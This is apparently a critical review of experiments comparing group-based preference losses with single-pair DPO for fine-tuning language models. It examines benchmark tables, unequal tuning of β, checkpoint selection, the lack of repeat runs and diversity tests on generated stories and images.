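Leng and colleagues trained every model in their comparison themselves. In the offline runs, 16 models with between 0.6 and 120 billion parameters wrote the responses, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored them. Training made one pass over about 146,000 prompts. The 4- and 7-billion-parameter policies learned from groups of 16 responses, and the 32-billion-parameter policy from groups of eight. All the preference losses included a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term.

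The table gives averages over 15 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and instruction following. Gemma's average leaves out two competition mathematics sets that were too hard for it.

| Training | Gemma-3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 39.0 | 47.3 |
| Positives only | 29.8 | 42.7 | 52.2 |
| DPO, random pair | 32.8 | 48.5 | 56.5 |
| DPO, best against worst | 31.7 | 50.5 | 58.4 |
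| Mean margin | 32.0 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| Set-level (MPO) | 32.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| All pairs | 31.8 | 52.0 | 59.6 |
| One against many | 32.8 | 50.9 | 58.4 |

Leng and colleagues found that group losses beat training on a random single pair for both OLMo models. For Gemma, three group losses score below random-pair DPO and the fourth equals it, so their conclusion that group losses consistently beat training on single pairs does not hold for that model.

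Group losses score higher than pairing the best response with the worst in ten of twelve cases, but by at most 1.5 points. The two exceptions are on the 32B model, where the mean-margin loss scores lower and the one-against-many loss scores the same. A developer who already pairs the best response with the worst can therefore expect a much smaller gain from switching to a group loss than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

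The gain also depends on the subject. This table separates the six mathematics benchmarks from the other nine.

| Training | 7B, mathematics | 7B, other | 32B, mathematics | 32B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 46.5 | 49.8 | 52.8 | 59.0 |
| DPO, best against worst | 51.1 | 50.2 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| Mean margin | 51.1 | 51.3 | 57.7 | 57.3 |
| Set-level (MPO) | 52.0 | 51.6 | 59.8 | 58.2 |
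| All pairs | 52.2 | 51.8 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| One against many | 52.6 | 49.7 | 58.5 | 58.3 |

On the 32B model, group losses add 4.9 to 7.0 points in mathematics, and the best-against-worst pair adds 6.6. On the other benchmarks, only the all-pairs loss improves on a random pair, by half a point.

### Unequal tuning of β

For the two smaller models, Leng and colleagues tried four values of β with random-pair DPO and each group loss. They ran best-against-worst DPO only at β = 2. The sweep for OLMo-3-7B shows how much this can matter:

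| Loss | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 48.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 43.3 |
| Mean margin | 49.8 | 50.4 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| Set-level (MPO) | 51.2 | 51.7 | 46.5 | 44.9 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 50.7 | 47.6 | 45.6 |
| One against many | 50.9 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

All pairs is the best group loss at β = 2, but the mean margin is best at β = 10, by more than three points. With β tuned, the four group losses are within 1.1 points of one another. Four of the five losses in the table do best at the edge of the tested β range, so their best β may lie outside it. The mean margin's low score on the 32B model could also be due to the choice of β, because that model was trained only at β = 2, the worst setting for this loss on the 7B model.

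With β = 2 for every loss, the best-against-worst pair (50.5) beats the mean margin on the 7B model and trails the other three group losses by 0.4 to 1.5 points. On Gemma, it beats every group loss except the mean margin. Using the same β isn't necessarily fair, since margins grow at different rates under different losses. But the group losses were tried at four settings, and the strongest pairwise baseline at only one.

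A single benchmark also strongly influences the choice of β. When β rises from 2 to 5, the all-pairs average falls by 1.3 points. Accuracy on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, falls from 73.8% to 53.5%, which is enough to explain the whole drop in the average. Most other scores barely change. The sudden fall on BBH may mean that the model started to format its answers differently, but checking this would require reading its outputs.

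### Checkpoints and missing repeat runs

Leng and colleagues tested each policy on mathematics every 100 steps. They then compared the final checkpoint to the one with the best mathematics score, and reported whichever did better overall.

This rule helps losses that peak early. The one-against-many loss reached its 32.8 on Gemma at step 200 of 1,139, and by the end of that run the average had fallen to 28.2, barely above the untrained model. The mean margin's 32.0 comes from step 100, whereas random-pair DPO reached its 32.8 at the final step. With every loss at its best β and final checkpoint, the group losses score between 31.1 and 31.9 on Gemma, all below DPO.

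The paper gives one score per setting, without repeat runs or error bars, but comparing checkpoints gives a rough idea of the noise. In several runs, the chosen checkpoint was step 1,100. By then, a linear schedule has cut the learning rate to about 3% of its initial value, so the policy can hardly change in the last 39 steps. Average scores still moved by 0.1 to 0.6 points over those steps, and scores on individual benchmarks moved much more. In the random-pair DPO run on OLMo-3-7B, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 85.2% on MATH500 and fell from 25.2% to 21.3% on AIME 2025.

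Two separate training runs would probably differ by more than two neighbouring checkpoints do, so the ranking of the group losses is not convincing. The lead of 2.4 to 3.5 points over a random pair on OLMo-3-7B is still fairly convincing.

The NLL term is another confound. It raises the probability of eight positive responses in a group of 16, but of only one in random-pair DPO. The group runs therefore train on more imitation targets as well as more comparisons. A cleaner baseline would combine a single-pair preference loss with an NLL term on all eight positives.

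### Mathematics with fresh samples

In the online experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base generated eight solutions per problem, and a program checked the final answers. Every loss used β = 5, with no sweep. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Loss | Without NLL term | With NLL term |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pair | 43.5 | 45.7 |
| Mean margin | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| Set-level (MPO) | 45.6 | 47.6 |
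| All pairs | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| One against many | 44.1 | 47.3 |

Training on the correct solutions alone gave 43.1. A random pair is a more reasonable baseline here than in the offline runs, because all correct solutions have the same reward and no pair is the best. Group losses also lead without the NLL term, so extra imitation can't be the only reason for their advantage.

With the term, the leads over DPO are 0.9 to 1.9 points. AMC23, which has only 40 problems, accounts for between a third of the lead (set-level) and all of it (all pairs). Leng and colleagues evaluated every five steps of a 100-step run and reported the best checkpoint, so each score is the highest of about 20 measurements. This inflates all the scores, especially those from the most erratic runs.

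### Why similar scores don't settle the question of equal positives

The four group losses treat A and B very differently once their scores diverge, yet the losses have similar benchmark averages. Similar averages are not enough to conclude that how a loss treats equally good responses doesn't matter.

These benchmarks mostly score one answer at a time, so accuracy can be the same whether a policy uses several correct solutions or only one. Nine of the 15 benchmarks used greedy decoding, which produces only one answer per question. Another four sampled with a top-p of 0.7, which keeps only the most likely next tokens that together reach 70% probability. If one correct next token has a probability of 75% and another has 25%, the second is never sampled, so its probability could fall almost to zero without lowering the score.

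The comparison also leaves out the losses most likely to do damage. All four of its group losses push every positive up. It does not include the equal-share loss, which can push a good response down, or any loss that ranks the positives.

The NLL term also hides differences between the losses, because it weights every positive response equally per token, including any that the set-level loss gives little weight. In the online runs, the group losses were 2.5 points apart without the term and 1.0 point apart with it, which fits this explanation, although single runs can't confirm it. The offline groups are also a poor test of ties, because the top eight of 16 responses had different rewards before the scores were discarded.

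### Tests that score a set of answers

Wang and colleagues measured variety directly when they compared the mean-margin loss with single pairs. In one test, they trained Llama 3 8B to write fiction. The positives for each prompt were five stories in five specified genres, and the negatives were stories by Llama 2 7B with no genre specified. GPT-4o judged the quality of new stories and identified their genres. In the table, a lower divergence means a more even mix of genres.

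| Loss | Stories per side | Quality, out of 14 | KL divergence from an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 10.57 | 0.170 |
| Mean margin | 3 | 10.67 | 0.126 |
| Mean margin | 5 | 11.48 | 0.142 |
| IPO | 1 | 10.62 | 0.125 |
| Squared mean margin | 3 | 11.19 | 0.094 |
| Squared mean margin | 5 | 10.81 | 0.050 |

Both mean-margin losses gave a more even mix than their single-pair versions. But switching from DPO to IPO helped as much as switching from one story to three, so limiting the margin may matter as much as using a set. Five stories were not always better than three, and the runs with larger sets also trained on more text.

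A test with an image generator separated the effect of comparison from that of imitation. The positives for each occupation were six images balanced by gender and race, and the negatives came from the original model. The chance that two randomly drawn images differ in gender, which can be at most 0.5, was 0.11 before training. It rose to 0.32 after fine-tuning on the balanced images alone, 0.28 with DPO on single pairs and 0.35 with the mean margin. The results for race followed the same order. Most of the improvement therefore came from copying good examples, and DPO did slightly worse than copying alone.

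The evidence that the mean margin has no advantage on clean labels is limited. To save money, Wang and colleagues relabelled only a fifth of the dataset, tested sets of at most three responses, and used GPT-4o to judge the trained models as well.

They did not try the all-pairs, set-level or one-against-many losses on any of these tasks.
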